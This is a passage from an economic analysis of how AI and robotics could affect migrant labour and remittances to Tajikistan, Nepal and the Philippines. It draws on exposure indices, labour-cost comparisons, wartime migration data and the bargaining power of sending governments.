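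Most Tajik income comes from Tajikistan. Weighting remittances at 47.9 per cent and domestic production at 52.1 per cent gives a score of about 0.26. This is a little high, because remittances are not part of GDP. If the country produces 100 and receives 47.9 from abroad, remittances are 32 per cent of the 147.9 total, and the score is about 0.25. Either score puts Tajikistan near the middle of the 141 countries rather than in the top quarter.

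### The jobs Tajiks do in Russia

Russia's score of 0.298 is an average that includes accountants, teachers and civil servants, jobs that few Tajik migrants do. According to ReliefWeb, the International Organization for Migration (IOM) interviewed 2,186 returned migrants in the summer of 2024. Of these, 97 per cent had come back from Russia and 45 per cent had worked in construction. The survey leaves out people who stayed in Russia, who may have better jobs, but Tajik migrants there usually work in construction, driving, warehouses and cleaning.

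The country scores give a rough idea of how such a workforce would rank. On the line that Murugan and colleagues fitted, each extra 10 percentage points of white-collar workers adds about 0.024 to a country's score, and a workforce with none would score about 0.18. This is the estimate to set against Russia's average:

| Weight on remittances | Tajikistan's score if migrants hold average jobs in the countries they work in (0.300) | Tajikistan's score if migrants hold no white-collar jobs (0.18) |
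| --- | --- | --- |
| 100%, as the paper appears to do | 0.300 | 0.18 |
| 47.9% (remittances ÷ GDP) | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 32.4% (remittances ÷ GDP plus remittances) | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Without remittances the score is 0.222, so remittances raise it in every row of the middle column and lower it in every row of the last. They raise the score only if more than about 16 per cent of Tajiks in Russia have white-collar jobs. The 0.18 is approximate, because the countries with the fewest office workers are mostly farming countries, and a builder's tasks differ from a farmer's. Shop and market work, which some Tajiks do, also scores higher than most manual work. But the direction seems fairly safe, because other measures also put the typical migrant jobs near the bottom. One American scale, reproduced in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), runs from 0 to 1 and gives hotel and house cleaners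 0.000, construction and mining jobs 0.069 on average, and computing and mathematical jobs 0.741. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of American occupations, puts construction labourers, heavy truck drivers and housekeeping cleaners in a group with relatively unpleasant working conditions and low AI exposure.

Russia's average exposure score has some relevance to Tajik workers, because a Tajik builder's job depends on Russians who can afford flats, but a high score is weak evidence about whether Tajiks will lose work. If AI put many Russian office workers out of work, they would buy fewer flats. But AI could just as well make them more productive and better paid, which would raise demand for builders through the scale effect, and the score doesn't measure which of these effects is more likely.

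#### Robots

The ILO's scores cover generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Machines that lay bricks or drive lorries would matter far more to Tajik workers. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) built a comparable index for such machines in *How exposed is work to robotics?* They listed 16 tasks robots might do, such as grasping objects or moving over rough ground, and had a language model rate how closely each task relates to 52 human abilities. They then scored 774 American occupations by how much each relies on those abilities.

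The table applies their figures to a plausible mix of Tajik jobs. The 45 per cent for construction comes from the IOM survey, and the other two shares are guesses. Exposure is measured in standard deviations above or below the average occupation.

| Work | Assumed share of Tajik workers | Exposure to language AI | Exposure to robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | 45% | −1.33 | +1.12 |
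| Transport and warehouses | 30% | −0.73 | +1.01 |
| Cleaning and grounds work | 25% | −1.12 | +0.69 |
| Whole mix | 100% | −1.10 | +0.98 |

The guesses hardly matter, because all three kinds of work are well below average in exposure to language AI and well above average in exposure to robots. Across 22 job families, the two rankings are almost exact opposites. Murugan and colleagues are therefore probably right that Tajikistan is more exposed than its domestic jobs suggest, but their index can't show this because it measures exposure to the wrong technology.

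Sartor and colleagues describe their scores as an upper bound. The scores ignore whether the robots exist yet, what they cost, and whether the law allows them, and they rank occupations but don't give an absolute level of risk. Low-skilled Tajiks earn about three times as much in Russia as for similar work at home, according to the World Bank. The average wage in Tajikistan was about $380 a month in July 2026, so they probably earn no more than about $1,100 in Russia. A machine that replaces one worker for $2,000 a month might pay for itself in the United States but not in Russia.

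Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, tried to allow for such differences by using a language model to judge whether automation made economic sense for 18,797 tasks in 124 countries. In low-income countries, 43.2 per cent of task judgements were that automation would make sense in the United States but not locally, compared with 6.7 per cent in high-income countries. Russia is much richer than the low-income countries, so the correction for Russian building sites should be smaller, though still downward. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, another ILO study, likewise find that standard scores overstate the effect of generative AI in developing countries, so the 0.222 for jobs in Tajikistan itself may be too high.

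### A model of automation and migration

Exposure scores apply to existing jobs. Zhou and Tyers (2019), in *Implications of Automation for Global Migration*, instead modelled how many people would want to move. Their model covers the world economy, with populations that grow and age at different rates and people who migrate in response to gaps in real wages between regions.

They assume that AI-driven automation continues a three-decade trend in which low-skilled workers have received a shrinking share of economic output. This hurts low-skilled workers everywhere, but most of all in young regions with high birth rates, where many more of them enter the labour market each year. Wages there fall further behind, so more people want to leave.

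In the model, more skilled migration increases global wage inequality. When skilled workers leave a developing region, those who remain are scarcer and earn more, so the gap between skilled and unskilled pay there becomes much wider. Skilled wages converge across regions, particularly if migration policies are more open.

Tajikistan is a young country short of jobs. Between 2019 and 2023 its working-age population grew by 469,000 and employment by about 162,000, according to ETF (2026), the European Union's training agency. The economy grew by 7.2 per cent a year between 2015 and 2023, but employment grew by only 1.3 per cent. If low-skilled workers in Tajikistan lost jobs to automation, *h*, their earnings at home in the earlier bargaining formula, would fall, and they would have to accept less in Russia.

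The model's assumptions date from before ChatGPT, and language models have mostly affected office tasks, so its premise that low-skilled workers lose most fits robots better than the AI that has spread since. The model is also about the supply of migrants, while Murugan and colleagues focus on the countries that pay them. More Tajiks could want to leave while fewer Russian employers want to hire them. Bhattarai and Adhikari (2026), in *Automation, Migration, and Development*, describe that combination for South Asia and North Africa, but as a framework rather than a forecast.

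### What is changing migration to Russia now

In March 2024 Tajik gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow. Police raids on building sites, markets and hostels became more frequent, and Russia passed a series of laws against migrants. Since February 2025 it has kept a register of foreigners without valid papers. People on the register can't drive, marry or use a bank account freely, and the police can expel them without a court order. Many regions bar migrants from driving taxis or delivering food. Jumaeva (2025) reports in *Central Asian migrants face Russia's cold shoulder* that construction and transport, where Central Asians usually work, have also begun to exclude them.

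The effect on migrant numbers has been modest. The IOM counted 618,097 Tajiks leaving to work abroad by September 2024, about 98 per cent of them for Russia, down 8 per cent from 673,285 a year earlier. The money they sent still rose sharply, according to Asia-Plus' *Restrictions, discrimination reportedly do not significantly stem Tajik migration flow to Russia* (2025). Labour migration fell by another 1.7 per cent in the first half of 2026, but the head of the statistics agency refused to give the total, according to Radio Azattyk's *В Таджикистане заявили о сокращении трудовой миграции за рубеж* (2026).

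No one knows how many Tajiks work in Russia. Asia-Plus' *How many Tajik migrants are working in Russia?* (2026) shows that Russian and international sources count different things, such as border crossings, departures for work and registered residents. Remittances suggest that many more Tajiks were working in Russia in 2024 than the 618,000 who left that year. If there were only 618,000, each would have sent home about $11,000, or roughly four-fifths of a year's pay at $1,100 a month. The other possible explanation is that some of the money was not wages.

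The war in Ukraine has taken Russian men out of the labour market, which helped to raise average pay in Russia by nearly a fifth in 2024, before adjusting for inflation. It has also made Russia more dangerous for migrants. Many Tajiks have taken Russian citizenship to avoid the permit system, and they can keep their Tajik citizenship, but the men become liable for military service. In May 2025 the head of Russia's Investigative Committee said that the authorities had sent about 20,000 recently naturalised men to the front. Recruiters also pressure detained migrants to sign army contracts. UN Women (2026) found that fear of mobilisation led some Central Asian men to put off going to Russia, and that in some places more women went instead.

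Tajik families also depend on the exchange rate, since migrants earn roubles. A transfer of 50,000 roubles was worth about $500 in January 2025, when the dollar bought roughly 100 roubles, and $612 in early November 2026, when it bought just under 82. Between 2013 and 2016 the rouble lost about half its value and Russia went into recession, and remittances to Tajikistan fell by more than half in dollars. The means of sending money can also change suddenly. In November 2026 the European Union imposed sanctions on Unistream, a Russian bank that Tajik migrants use for transfers, according to *Putin Visits Tajikistan as Pressure Mounts on Migrants in Russia* (Bland, 2026).

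None of these changes is related to robots, and some are larger than most plausible effects of automation over the next few years. An exposure score can't be converted into dollars, so it is impossible to say how much remittances would fall if the score rose from 0.222 to 0.300.

Russia's restrictions could still speed up automation, as the loss of the braceros did on American farms. Driverless lorries have carried freight between Moscow and St Petersburg since 2023, and regional bans on migrant taxi drivers and couriers give companies more reason to try machines. But Russia uses far fewer industrial robots than western Europe or China, and sanctions make foreign ones harder to buy. Russia has also looked for workers elsewhere and signed a labour agreement with India in December 2025.

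### Tajikistan's leverage

Russia has used Tajik workers as leverage more effectively than Tajikistan has. In November 2011 a Tajik court sentenced two pilots, one of them Russian, to eight and a half years in prison for smuggling and illegal border crossing. Russia rounded up and deported several hundred Tajiks, and its chief public health official suggested banning all migrants from Tajikistan. The pilots were free within two weeks of the verdict.

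Tajikistan has done better when it had something other than labour to offer. Russia keeps one of its largest foreign military bases there, close to the Afghan border. In October 2012 the two governments agreed to extend the base's stay until 2042, and during the same visit Russia agreed to let Tajiks have work permits for up to three years. Tajikistan then took a year to ratify the base agreement while it waited for the benefits. Using robots on Russian building sites would not make the base less useful to Russia, just as automation in the United States would not make Mexico's border enforcement less useful to Washington.

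Tajikistan has also declined to join the Eurasian Economic Union, Russia's trade bloc, whose members' citizens can work in Russia without a permit. Joining may be the most valuable concession Tajikistan can still offer Russia, though Russian police have also raided workers from Kyrgyzstan, which joined in 2015.

Tajikistan can hardly withhold workers from Russia. In April 2024, after border guards had held hundreds of Tajiks at Moscow's airports, the foreign ministry in Dushanbe advised citizens not to travel to Russia unless they had to. Hundreds of thousands went anyway. The 618,097 who left by September equalled almost a quarter of all the jobs in Tajikistan, so the country could not absorb them if they came home. Russian employers can also hire Uzbeks, who speak as much Russian and need the same permits. By the earlier formula, that competition already limits what Tajiks can ask for,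 and a machine would lower their pay only if it were cheaper than an Uzbek worker.

Other destinations would help more than a ban. Kazakhstan had over 185,000 registered Tajik workers in October 2025, according to Asia-Plus' *Invisible contribution*. The Migration Policy Institute reports that Central Asian governments are promoting work in South Korea, Britain and the Baltic countries, though far more workers still go to Russia. Tajikistan's government places some workers in Russia through an organised recruitment scheme, which should give it more say over their contracts. The scheme sent 13,400 people in 2024, 31,100 in 2025 and 17,200 in the first half of 2026, according to Infox's *Количество трудовых мигрантов из Таджикистана в России растет* (2026). Even at its largest, the scheme covered only about one departing worker in twenty.

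The labour ministry's office in Russia also helps migrants whose employers don't pay them. Radio Azattyk reports that migrants recovered 32.5 million roubles, about $405,000, in the first ten months of 2026. That is well under a dollar for each Tajik working there. *Rahmon and Putin Discuss Migration, Afghanistan and Military Cooperation in Dushanbe* (Piedra, 2026) reports that migrants were high on the agenda when Putin met President Emomali Rahmon that November, alongside the military matters on which Tajikistan has more to offer.

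## Nepali workers in the Gulf

Nepal, like Tajikistan, earns much of its income from citizens working in countries that can easily replace them with other workers. Remittances reached 35.8 per cent of its GDP in the fiscal year that ended in mid-July 2026, according to the World Bank's *Nepal Development Update (October 2026)*. More than half of the Nepalis working abroad are in the six Gulf monarchies. Governments there have ambitious plans for robots and AI, but employers still mostly use people because foreign labour is cheap. A war abruptly reduced Gulf hiring in 2026, but Nepal's remittances still rose.

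### Who works there and what they send

About 1.9 million Nepalis are in the Gulf, roughly 60 per cent of those abroad, according to Nepal's foreign ministry (Karki, 2026, *West Asia conflict slows down intake of Nepalis in foreign jobs*). *Nepali workers' outflow to GCC drops by 47 %* (2026) counts 478,144 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 383,865 in Saudi Arabia, 357,000 in Qatar and 175,000 in Kuwait, or 1.39 million across the four countries. Some of the remaining Nepalis are in Bahrain and Oman, and some presumably work without registering.

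Most Nepali workers in the Gulf do manual or service jobs. In 2016/17 more than half of the Nepalis bound for Qatar were general labourers, while masons and drivers made up about 8 per cent each, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Unskilled workers dominate Nepali labour force abroad* (2018). Officials classed 69.5 per cent of departing workers as skilled in 2023/24, up from 32.6 per cent in 2019/20, according to New Business Age's *Majority of Nepali Workers Going Abroad Now Skilled*. The rise is so steep that part of it probably reflects a change in how officials label jobs.

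Estimates of how much the Gulf contributes to Nepal's economy vary. The Asian Development Bank put remittances from West Asia at 8.1 per cent of GDP (Peoples' Review, *War could hit Nepal's remittance-driven economy badly*, 2026). *The Cost of One Corridor* (Pandey, 2026) puts the region's share of all remittances at about 40 per cent, which would be 14 per cent of GDP at Nepal's latest ratio of remittances to GDP. Even the lower figure is more than twice the share of GDP that Mexico receives in remittances from all countries.

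If the Gulf hosts 60 per cent of Nepali workers abroad and supplies 40 per cent of the money sent home, the average Nepali elsewhere abroad sends about 2.25 times as much as the average one in the Gulf. The gap between workers is probably smaller, because some of the money from outside the Gulf comes from students and settled emigrants.

### Sponsorship and bargaining

Gulf governments admit foreign workers through a sponsorship system called kafala. Each worker's sponsor, a citizen or a local company, takes legal responsibility for him and in return has a great deal of control over whether he can change jobs or leave the country. Bahrain and the UAE have dropped the rule that a worker needs his employer's consent to change jobs, and Qatar and Saudi Arabia have loosened their rules. But the Migration Policy Institute's *As the Gulf Region Seeks a Pivot* concludes that the reforms mainly help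 highly skilled foreigners. Domestic workers, farm workers and men whom companies recruit in bulk gain little.

Workers also have few ways to complain. In June 2026 Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International reported that police in several Gulf states were checking workers' phones at random for pictures of the war, and that companies were warning staff not to post anything (Human Rights Watch, *Gulf States*, 2026). Some workers had become afraid to report that their employer was giving them no work.

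Nepalis who lose Gulf jobs have few good job options at home. *Is employment for Nepalis in the Gulf and Malaysia now easy or difficult?* (Karki, 2025) reports that about 500,000 people enter Nepal's labour market each year, and that not all of them can find a job at the minimum wage of 19,550 rupees (about $130) a month. One restaurant worker in Kuwait told Human Rights Watch that he earned $485. Gulf employers can also recruit Bangladeshis, Indians or Kenyans instead, and some Gulf governments cap the number of workers from any one country, partly to guarantee a supply of cheaper ones. As with Tajiks in Russia, this competition holds down Nepalis' pay even without automation.

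Nepal's relationship with the UAE is one-sided. After youth-led protests brought down Nepal's government in September 2025, the UAE stopped issuing labour and visit visas to Nepalis for nearly three months. From December it required a certified police report, which cost each worker about 14,000 rupees. The UAE's share of Nepal's new migrant workers fell from almost 40 per cent the year before to 25 per cent.

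### Why Gulf employers could automate quickly

*The future of migrant work in the GCC*, written around 2019 by Steffen Hertog, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, sets out the case for and against rapid automation. Foreign workers rarely belong to unions and have little influence on policy, so no organised group would resist if a company reorganised its workplace around machines. Many Gulf firms also use so little technology that they could automate a lot of work with existing equipment, especially in construction. Hertog cites a McKinsey estimate that more than 93 per cent of the labour automation could save in the UAE is in jobs held by foreigners.

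Governments add to the pressure by requiring private companies to hire citizens. Emirati firms with 50 or more employees, for example, must fill 10 per cent of their skilled positions with citizens by 2026. Citizens usually cost more to employ than foreigners, so Hertog expects such quotas to encourage automation. A company that replaces ten foreign labourers with a machine and two foreign technicians can also meet a quota more easily, because it employs fewer foreigners.

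Companies have not done this on a large scale mainly because foreign labour is so cheap. In 2012 wages made up only 32 per cent of the UAE's private non-oil output, compared with a typical 60 per cent or more in other countries. Hertog also suspected many residents like having people to pack their groceries and carry their luggage. He expected the Gulf to move gradually towards fewer, more skilled migrants, and thought oil prices might matter more than technology in the short run.

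He also points out that automation elsewhere could delay automation in the Gulf. If machines reduced wages for less skilled workers around the world, more people would look for jobs in the Gulf and accept less pay, so Gulf employers would have less reason to buy machines. Nepal could then keep its Gulf jobs for longer but earn less from them.

The economist Georges Naufal is more alarmed. In *Navigating the AI Revolution* (2025), a brief for the Gulf Research Center, he expects AI to displace foreigners in low-skilled and routine work, reduce their wages and perhaps reduce remittances, though he concedes that the data do not allow a robust estimate of any of this. His list of threatened occupations includes data-entry clerks, paralegals and truck drivers. Language models threaten the clerks much more directly than manual workers. Most Nepalis in the Gulf do manual work, so the danger to them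 would come from robots, as it would for Tajik builders.

### What a machine has to beat

Qatar's minimum wage is 1,000 riyals a month plus 800 for food and housing, about $495 in all. With a visa, flights and insurance, a labourer might cost his employer $600 a month, or just under $3 an hour for a 48-hour week. A visa worker on an American farm costs about $28 an hour by the earlier estimate. A machine that rents for $5,000 a month would therefore roughly break even on an American farm by replacing one picker, but in Doha it would have to replace more than eight labourers.

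Low labour costs help to explain why construction machines have made so little difference to Gulf employment. Dubai announced in 2016 that it wanted a quarter of new buildings to use 3D printing by 2030, but such buildings are still rare. In early 2025 NEOM, Saudi Arabia's project to build new cities in the north-west, agreed to set up a venture with the South Korean builder Samsung C&T to assemble steel reinforcement with robots. The partners expected the robots to cut the hours of work by 80 per cent. At Doha's labour costs, removing eight workers from a crew of ten would save about $4,800 a month, which is less than the cost of one American construction worker. A factory that serves a giant project can spread the cost of its robots over a vast amount of steel, but Saudi Arabia has since halted several NEOM projects. About 80,000 Nepalis used to work at NEOM, and Nepal has probably lost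 more jobs to those cuts than to construction robots.

Driverless taxis look more competitive. In November 2025, Uber and the Chinese company WeRide began carrying paying passengers in Abu Dhabi in cars without drivers. By early 2026 WeRide had about 200 robotaxis in the Middle East, and the two companies planned at least 1,200 by 2027. Baidu, another Chinese company, plans 1,000 in Dubai by 2028. These numbers are still small compared with the roughly 13,000 ordinary taxis in Dubai alone.

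Suppose two drivers share a Dubai taxi day and night, and each costs the company $1,000 a month, or $24,000 a year for both. Baidu has priced its latest robotaxi at under $30,000, not much more than an ordinary car, so the price of the vehicle is no longer the obstacle. The car still needs remote staff to help when it gets stuck. If one person can watch ten cars, covering that job around the clock takes about five people, and at $20,000 a year each they add $10,000 per car. The robotaxi is then cheaper if its software, maps and extra repairs cost less than $14,000 a year, which is tight but plausible. In San Francisco, two full-time drivers would cost more than $100,000 a year, so the same car would save far more there.

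These rough figures suggest that driving could be the first large migrant occupation in the Gulf where machines become cheaper than people. Governments may automate it even before then. Dubai wants a quarter of all journeys to be driverless by 2030, including those on its driverless metro, and is prepared to use regulation and its own transport companies to reach that target. The direct damage to Nepal would be limited if drivers still make up about one in thirteen of its migrant workers, as they did among those bound for Qatar in 2016/17.

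Automated delivery is at an earlier stage. Dubai started with three food-delivery robots in one district in 2023, and companies have since run small numbers of robots and drones in a few others. It is hard for the machines to undercut a motorbike rider who earns a few hundred dollars a month and can carry a meal up to the fortieth floor.

AI is spreading faster in offices. Abu Dhabi's government set aside 13 billion dirhams, about $3.5 billion, for a plan to build AI into all its work by 2027, with more than 200 applications. Naufal reports that a virtual assistant at Dubai's utility company has handled almost 7 million queries. Naufal also reports that more than 60 per cent of senior executives in one Gulf survey said their organisation used AI in at least one business function. This mostly changes the jobs of citizens, Indians, Egyptians and Filipinos.

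### Fewer foreigners, or more?

Gulf governments say they want fewer low-paid foreigners and more highly skilled ones. Saudi Arabia quadrupled its fees on foreign residents and their families in 2017. Between 2015 and 2021 the number of foreign workers in the region fell by nearly a fifth, partly because of the pandemic, but it has since recovered. From early 2022 to mid-2024 the number of highly skilled foreigners in Saudi private companies grew by 48 per cent. The number of low-skilled foreigners also grew, by 25 per cent, because they were needed to build the projects meant to attract skilled workers. Highly skilled workers stayed at about 16 per cent of the foreign workforce.

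In 2025 the software company ServiceNow and the education company Pearson forecast that the Saudi and Emirati workforces would each grow by about 12 per cent by 2030 despite AI. ServiceNow sells AI software, so it benefits from a forecast that AI and employment will grow together. The forecast also predates the war. But growth of a little over 2 per cent a year is not extravagant for countries that were expanding much faster.

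Even if the forecast is right, the Gulf may not need more Nepali workers. Suppose citizens hold 25 of a country's 100 jobs and foreigners hold 75. If total employment grows to 112 and citizens take all 12 new jobs, the number of foreign workers stays at 75. Saudi Arabia, which has many citizens looking for work, could come close to this. The UAE has too few citizens to do so and would have to fill most new jobs with foreigners or machines.

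### The 2026 war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began striking Iran, which retaliated with missile attacks around the region. Gulf hotels emptied within days, and Qatar's gas exports, the mainstay of its economy, suffered. The Kathmandu Post's *Gulf job opportunities are narrowing for Nepalis* (2026) reported in September that new labour approvals had fallen by 52 per cent since the war began.

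The war explains only part of that, because new approvals were already falling as a result of the UAE's visa restrictions and the cuts at NEOM. Nepal's government then stopped issuing permits for the Gulf on 1 March to protect its citizens, and did not fully lift the suspension until 20 April. In August Nepali recruiters also stopped work. Approvals for Qatar are a better guide to employers' demand, because they cover a longer period, mostly after the suspension. The Kathmandu Post's *Qatar's economic slump puts Nepali workers' jobs at risk* (2026) reports 28,104 new approvals in the six months to mid-September, 35 per cent fewer than a year earlier.

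The table compares fiscal year 2025–26, when the war began, with the year before. Nepal's fiscal year runs from mid-July to mid-July, so the first seven months of 2025–26 came before the war.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New labour approvals, first ten months | 452,311 | 367,100 |
| All permits including renewals, full year | 839,266 | 792,187 |
| Remittances as share of GDP | 27.8% | 35.8% |
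| Foreign-exchange reserves at year end | $19.5bn | $25.3bn |

Total labour permits fell by less than 6 per cent (Peoples' Review, *Nepali labour migration falls below 800,000 after three years*, 2026). The World Bank puts the fall in new migrants over the full year at 19.6 per cent, which implies that renewals rose by about 16 per cent. The decline fell on men hoping to go abroad for the first time, while those who already had jobs there kept them.

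#### Why the money kept coming

Forecasters had expected the war to reduce remittances. According to DW, the consultancy Capital Economics estimated that remittances from the Gulf would fall by about 5 per cent if the war lasted a few weeks, and by around 30 per cent if it lasted three months or more and badly damaged energy infrastructure. In April the World Bank warned of a sharp drop that would hurt poor rural families in Nepal, and forecast economic growth of 2.3 per cent for the year. Actual growth was 3.9 per cent.

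Nepal received $4.6 billion in remittances in the quarter to mid-October 2026, 16.7 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Review Nepal's *Remittances Surge 27% to NPR 703.7 Billion in Q1* (2026). None of these sources gives a separate figure for the Gulf, so remittances from there may have fallen. But a fall of 30 per cent is hard to believe, because if the Gulf supplied 40 per cent of the money a year earlier, remittances from everywhere else would have had to grow by almost half.

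The simplest explanation is that remittances come from everyone already abroad, and most of them stayed in work. *Nepal receives Rs7 billion in remittances daily* (Prasain, 2026) quotes the migration researcher Jeevan Baniya as saying that Nepali workers had suffered no major job losses. The World Bank also points to larger transfers per migrant, more migrants working in better-paying countries, a weaker rupee against the dollar, and wider use of banks and apps. When migrants switch from hundi, an informal transfer network, to banks, the official total rises without making their families any richer.

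Some of the increase could therefore fade. Remittances grew by 31.9 per cent in dollars in the nine months to mid-April, but only about half as fast in the quarter to mid-October. Growth slowed even though that quarter included the run-up to Nepal's main festivals and the weeks after a flood on 26 August that killed at least 1,453 people, when migrants had an obvious reason to send extra. Huang found that remittances usually follow changes in migration by a year or two, so the fall in recruitment in 2026 would mostly affect remittances in 2027 and 2028.

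#### Who lost

Some families have suffered heavy losses that do not show in the national totals. A chef at a five-star hotel in Abu Dhabi told The Kathmandu Post that his employer had sent him home on unpaid leave in March. Seven months later he was still losing about 7,000 dirhams ($1,900) a month, and he could not take another job because the hotel had not formally dismissed him. When Nepal suspended permits, about 20,500 people who already had visas could not leave, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Over 2,000 Nepali denied labour permits daily* (2026). Many still owed money they had borrowed to pay recruitment fees.

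Families that depend on a single migrant are most at risk. The World Bank has estimated that 2.6 million more Nepalis would have been poor without remittances. The record inflow has not created many jobs at home. Banks have plenty of money to lend, but private credit rose only from 95.7 to 95.9 per cent of GDP over the year. Youth unemployment is above 20 per cent, so a returning worker's prospects have hardly improved.

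### What the government could demand

Nepal's central bank had enough reserves in July 2026 to pay for 19.6 months of imports, against a required minimum of seven. Remittances were about $15 billion a year. The Gulf's 40 per cent share would be about $6 billion, which the reserves could replace for around four years. In theory, Nepal could hold out in a dispute with the Gulf far longer than most labour-exporting countries.

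The reserves give the government little leverage, because the families who would lose their income can't draw on them. The government suspended permits as a safety measure, but the suspension worked like a short deployment ban. It ended after seven weeks, partly because of "high demand from workers", a labour ministry spokesman told Reuters (Oman Observer's *Nepal resumes issuing permits for workers headed to the Middle East*). Nearly 69,000 Nepalis do domestic work in Kuwait despite a longer-standing Nepali ban.

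Nepali recruiters won one concession from Saudi Arabia. From June 2026, workers in five occupations were to pass a skills test, costing about 15,000 rupees each, before they could get a visa. The agencies protested that Nepal had not agreed to this, and the testing company put the programme on hold. The suspension benefits workers, but it cost Saudi employers almost nothing and had no effect on wages.

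Nepali workers have gained more from other destinations than from their government's diplomacy. In the first eleven months of the 2025–26 fiscal year, more than 53,000 Nepalis got new approvals to work in 24 European countries, more than one in eight of all new approvals, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Europe emerges as major destination for Nepali workers* (2026). Pay there can be almost double that in the Gulf. Nepal has no labour agreement with most of these countries, so workers travel individually and fraud is common. Nepal sent proposals to 16 European governments, but more than a year later none had replied.

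### How a slow loss to machines would differ

Gulf hotels will probably want their staff back when tourists return, but a taxi company that has switched to driverless cars will not need its drivers again. For several years, though, a permanent decline in demand for workers could do less visible damage than the war, because those already abroad would keep sending money.

Suppose a million Nepalis work in the Gulf, and each year a fifth of them return home and employers hire 200,000 replacements. In a war, hiring halves for one year and then returns to normal. With gradual automation, hiring falls by 10 per cent every year. In both cases, suppose each worker sends 4.8 per cent more money home each year, the average growth implied by IFAD's figures for 2016 to 2025.

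| | Start | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers abroad, one-year war | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 959,000 | 987,000 |
| Workers abroad, gradual automation | 1,000,000 | 980,000 | 801,000 | 542,000 |
| Remittances, gradual automation (start = 100) | 100 | 103 | 101 | 86 |

With gradual automation, hiring is down by 41 per cent after five years, but remittances are slightly higher than at the start. A finance ministry that tracked only remittances would not see them fall below their starting level until the sixth year, when about a quarter of the jobs had gone. The table's pay assumptions are optimistic, since cheaper machines should also hold down the wages of the workers who remain. If each worker sent the same amount every year, remittances would fall as fast as the number of workers.

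The losers would mostly be young Nepalis who never left, as in Lesotho after the South African mines stopped recruiting there. With no mass return or evacuation, the problem would be easier to ignore. Nepal's government would also find it harder to ask the Gulf states for anything, because no single layoff or expulsion would give it a reason to open talks. At the same time, its threat to withhold workers would weaken as one occupation after another was automated.

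Permits would give an earlier warning than remittances. New approvals made up 60 per cent of all Nepali labour permits in 2024–25 and, on the World Bank's figures, about 51 per cent in 2025–26. In the month to mid-June 2026 they made up 48 per cent, with 29,371 new approvals and 31,701 renewals (Himal Press' *Foreign employment approvals down 4.99% in 11 months*). The war and the visa restrictions are enough to explain that fall. If Gulf economies recovered and new approvals kept falling for drivers but rose for masons, automation would be the more likely cause.

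## Filipino domestic workers and seafarers

The Philippine government sets minimum pay and conditions for its workers abroad and refuses to let them leave on a contract that falls short. Nepal's government, by contrast, can stop people leaving for the Gulf but has little influence over what they earn there. The Philippine rules work better for seafarers, whose employers face a common minimum wage wherever they recruit, than for domestic workers, whose employers can hire women from Kenya or Ethiopia for less. Robots have replaced few workers in either group so far.

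Filipinos abroad sent home $35.6 billion through banks in 2025, roughly 7 per cent of the country's GDP (Cepeda, *Filipino migrant workers and the Iran war's impact*, 2026). Land-based workers sent $28.5 billion of this and seafarers $7.1 billion, a fifth of the total (BusinessWorld, *OFW remittances hit record $35.6B*, 2026). Growth has slowed a little since the war in the Gulf began. Remittances in September 2026 were $3.20 billion, 2.6 per cent more than a year earlier (Radyo Pilipinas, *Cash remittances, umakyat sa US$3.20 bilyon nitong Setyembre*, 2026). The central bank expects 3 per cent growth for the year (Guay, *OFW remittances face a slowdown as global uncertainties grow*, 2026).

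The land figure includes money from Filipinos who have settled abroad permanently, so it doesn't show how much domestic workers send. About 42 per cent of it comes from the United States, though that share is inflated because transfers routed through American banks count as American. Saudi Arabia is next with 8 per cent. The Philippines depends less on any one Gulf country than Tajikistan does on Russia, so Manila can risk a dispute with any one of them.

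### Licences, contracts and bans

The Philippine system for sending workers abroad dates from 1974. *Distortions in the International Migrant Labor Market* (McKenzie, Theoharides and Yang, 2014) describes how it worked in the years the paper covers. Workers could leave only with a job contract, usually arranged through a government-licensed private recruiter. Philippine labour officers in the destination country checked the contract. The wage had to be at least the highest of the destination's legal minimum, the minimum in any agreement between the two governments, and the Philippine minimum. Officers also rejected pay below the going rate for the occupation.

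If an employer abroad didn't pay, the worker could bring a claim against the recruiter in the Philippine labour courts, and the government could suspend the recruiter's licence. A Philippine court can reach an agency in Manila more easily than a household in Riyadh. The Department of Migrant Workers, created by a 2021 law, now runs most of this system.

Far more Filipinos want these jobs than can get them. In a 2010 Gallup poll, 51 per cent of adults said they would like to work abroad temporarily, which would be about 26 million people, compared with the 2 million who were doing so. Without minimum terms, many of those who want to go would presumably accept lower pay.

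McKenzie and colleagues used government records of every new land-based contract between 1992 and 2009 to test how changes in demand affect Filipino workers' hiring and pay. When a destination's economy grew by an extra 1 per cent, it hired about 1.5 per cent more Filipinos, but their pay did not change detectably. Minimum wages explain this pattern well, because employers who must already pay more than workers would accept don't need to raise wages in a boom and can't cut them in a slump. This supports the earlier point that automation under a wage floor reduces jobs rather than pay.

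The government's harshest measure is the deployment ban. In 1988 it stopped domestic workers from leaving for any country, then exempted places whose protections it considered adequate. Later bans have mostly targeted one country after a killing or during a war. They usually cover only new recruits, so workers already abroad keep sending money home. This limits the Philippines' loss of remittances, but it also puts less pressure on the destination, which keeps its existing workers.

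### The $400 minimum wage

During the 2006 war in Lebanon, the Philippines evacuated many of its domestic workers, and their accounts of rape and confinement caused an outcry at home. That December the government announced that domestic workers could no longer leave on contracts paying less than $400 a month, twice the usual rate in much of the Middle East. It also abolished the fees that recruiters charged them. Recruiters and women hoping to go abroad rallied in Manila against the rule, and some of the women said they would work for less. The government put off enforcement until March 2007 but kept the $400 minimum.

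McKenzie and colleagues studied 18 destinations where domestic workers had typically earned less than $400, including Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Singapore. They compared these workers with Filipino domestic workers in 21 better-paying places, such as Hong Kong and Italy, and separately with Filipinos who went to the same 18 destinations for other jobs.

| Comparison group | Contract pay | New hires | Total pay of new hires |
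| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic workers in better-paying places | +27% | −45% | −31% |
| Filipinos in other jobs in the same 18 places | +46% | −43% | −17% |

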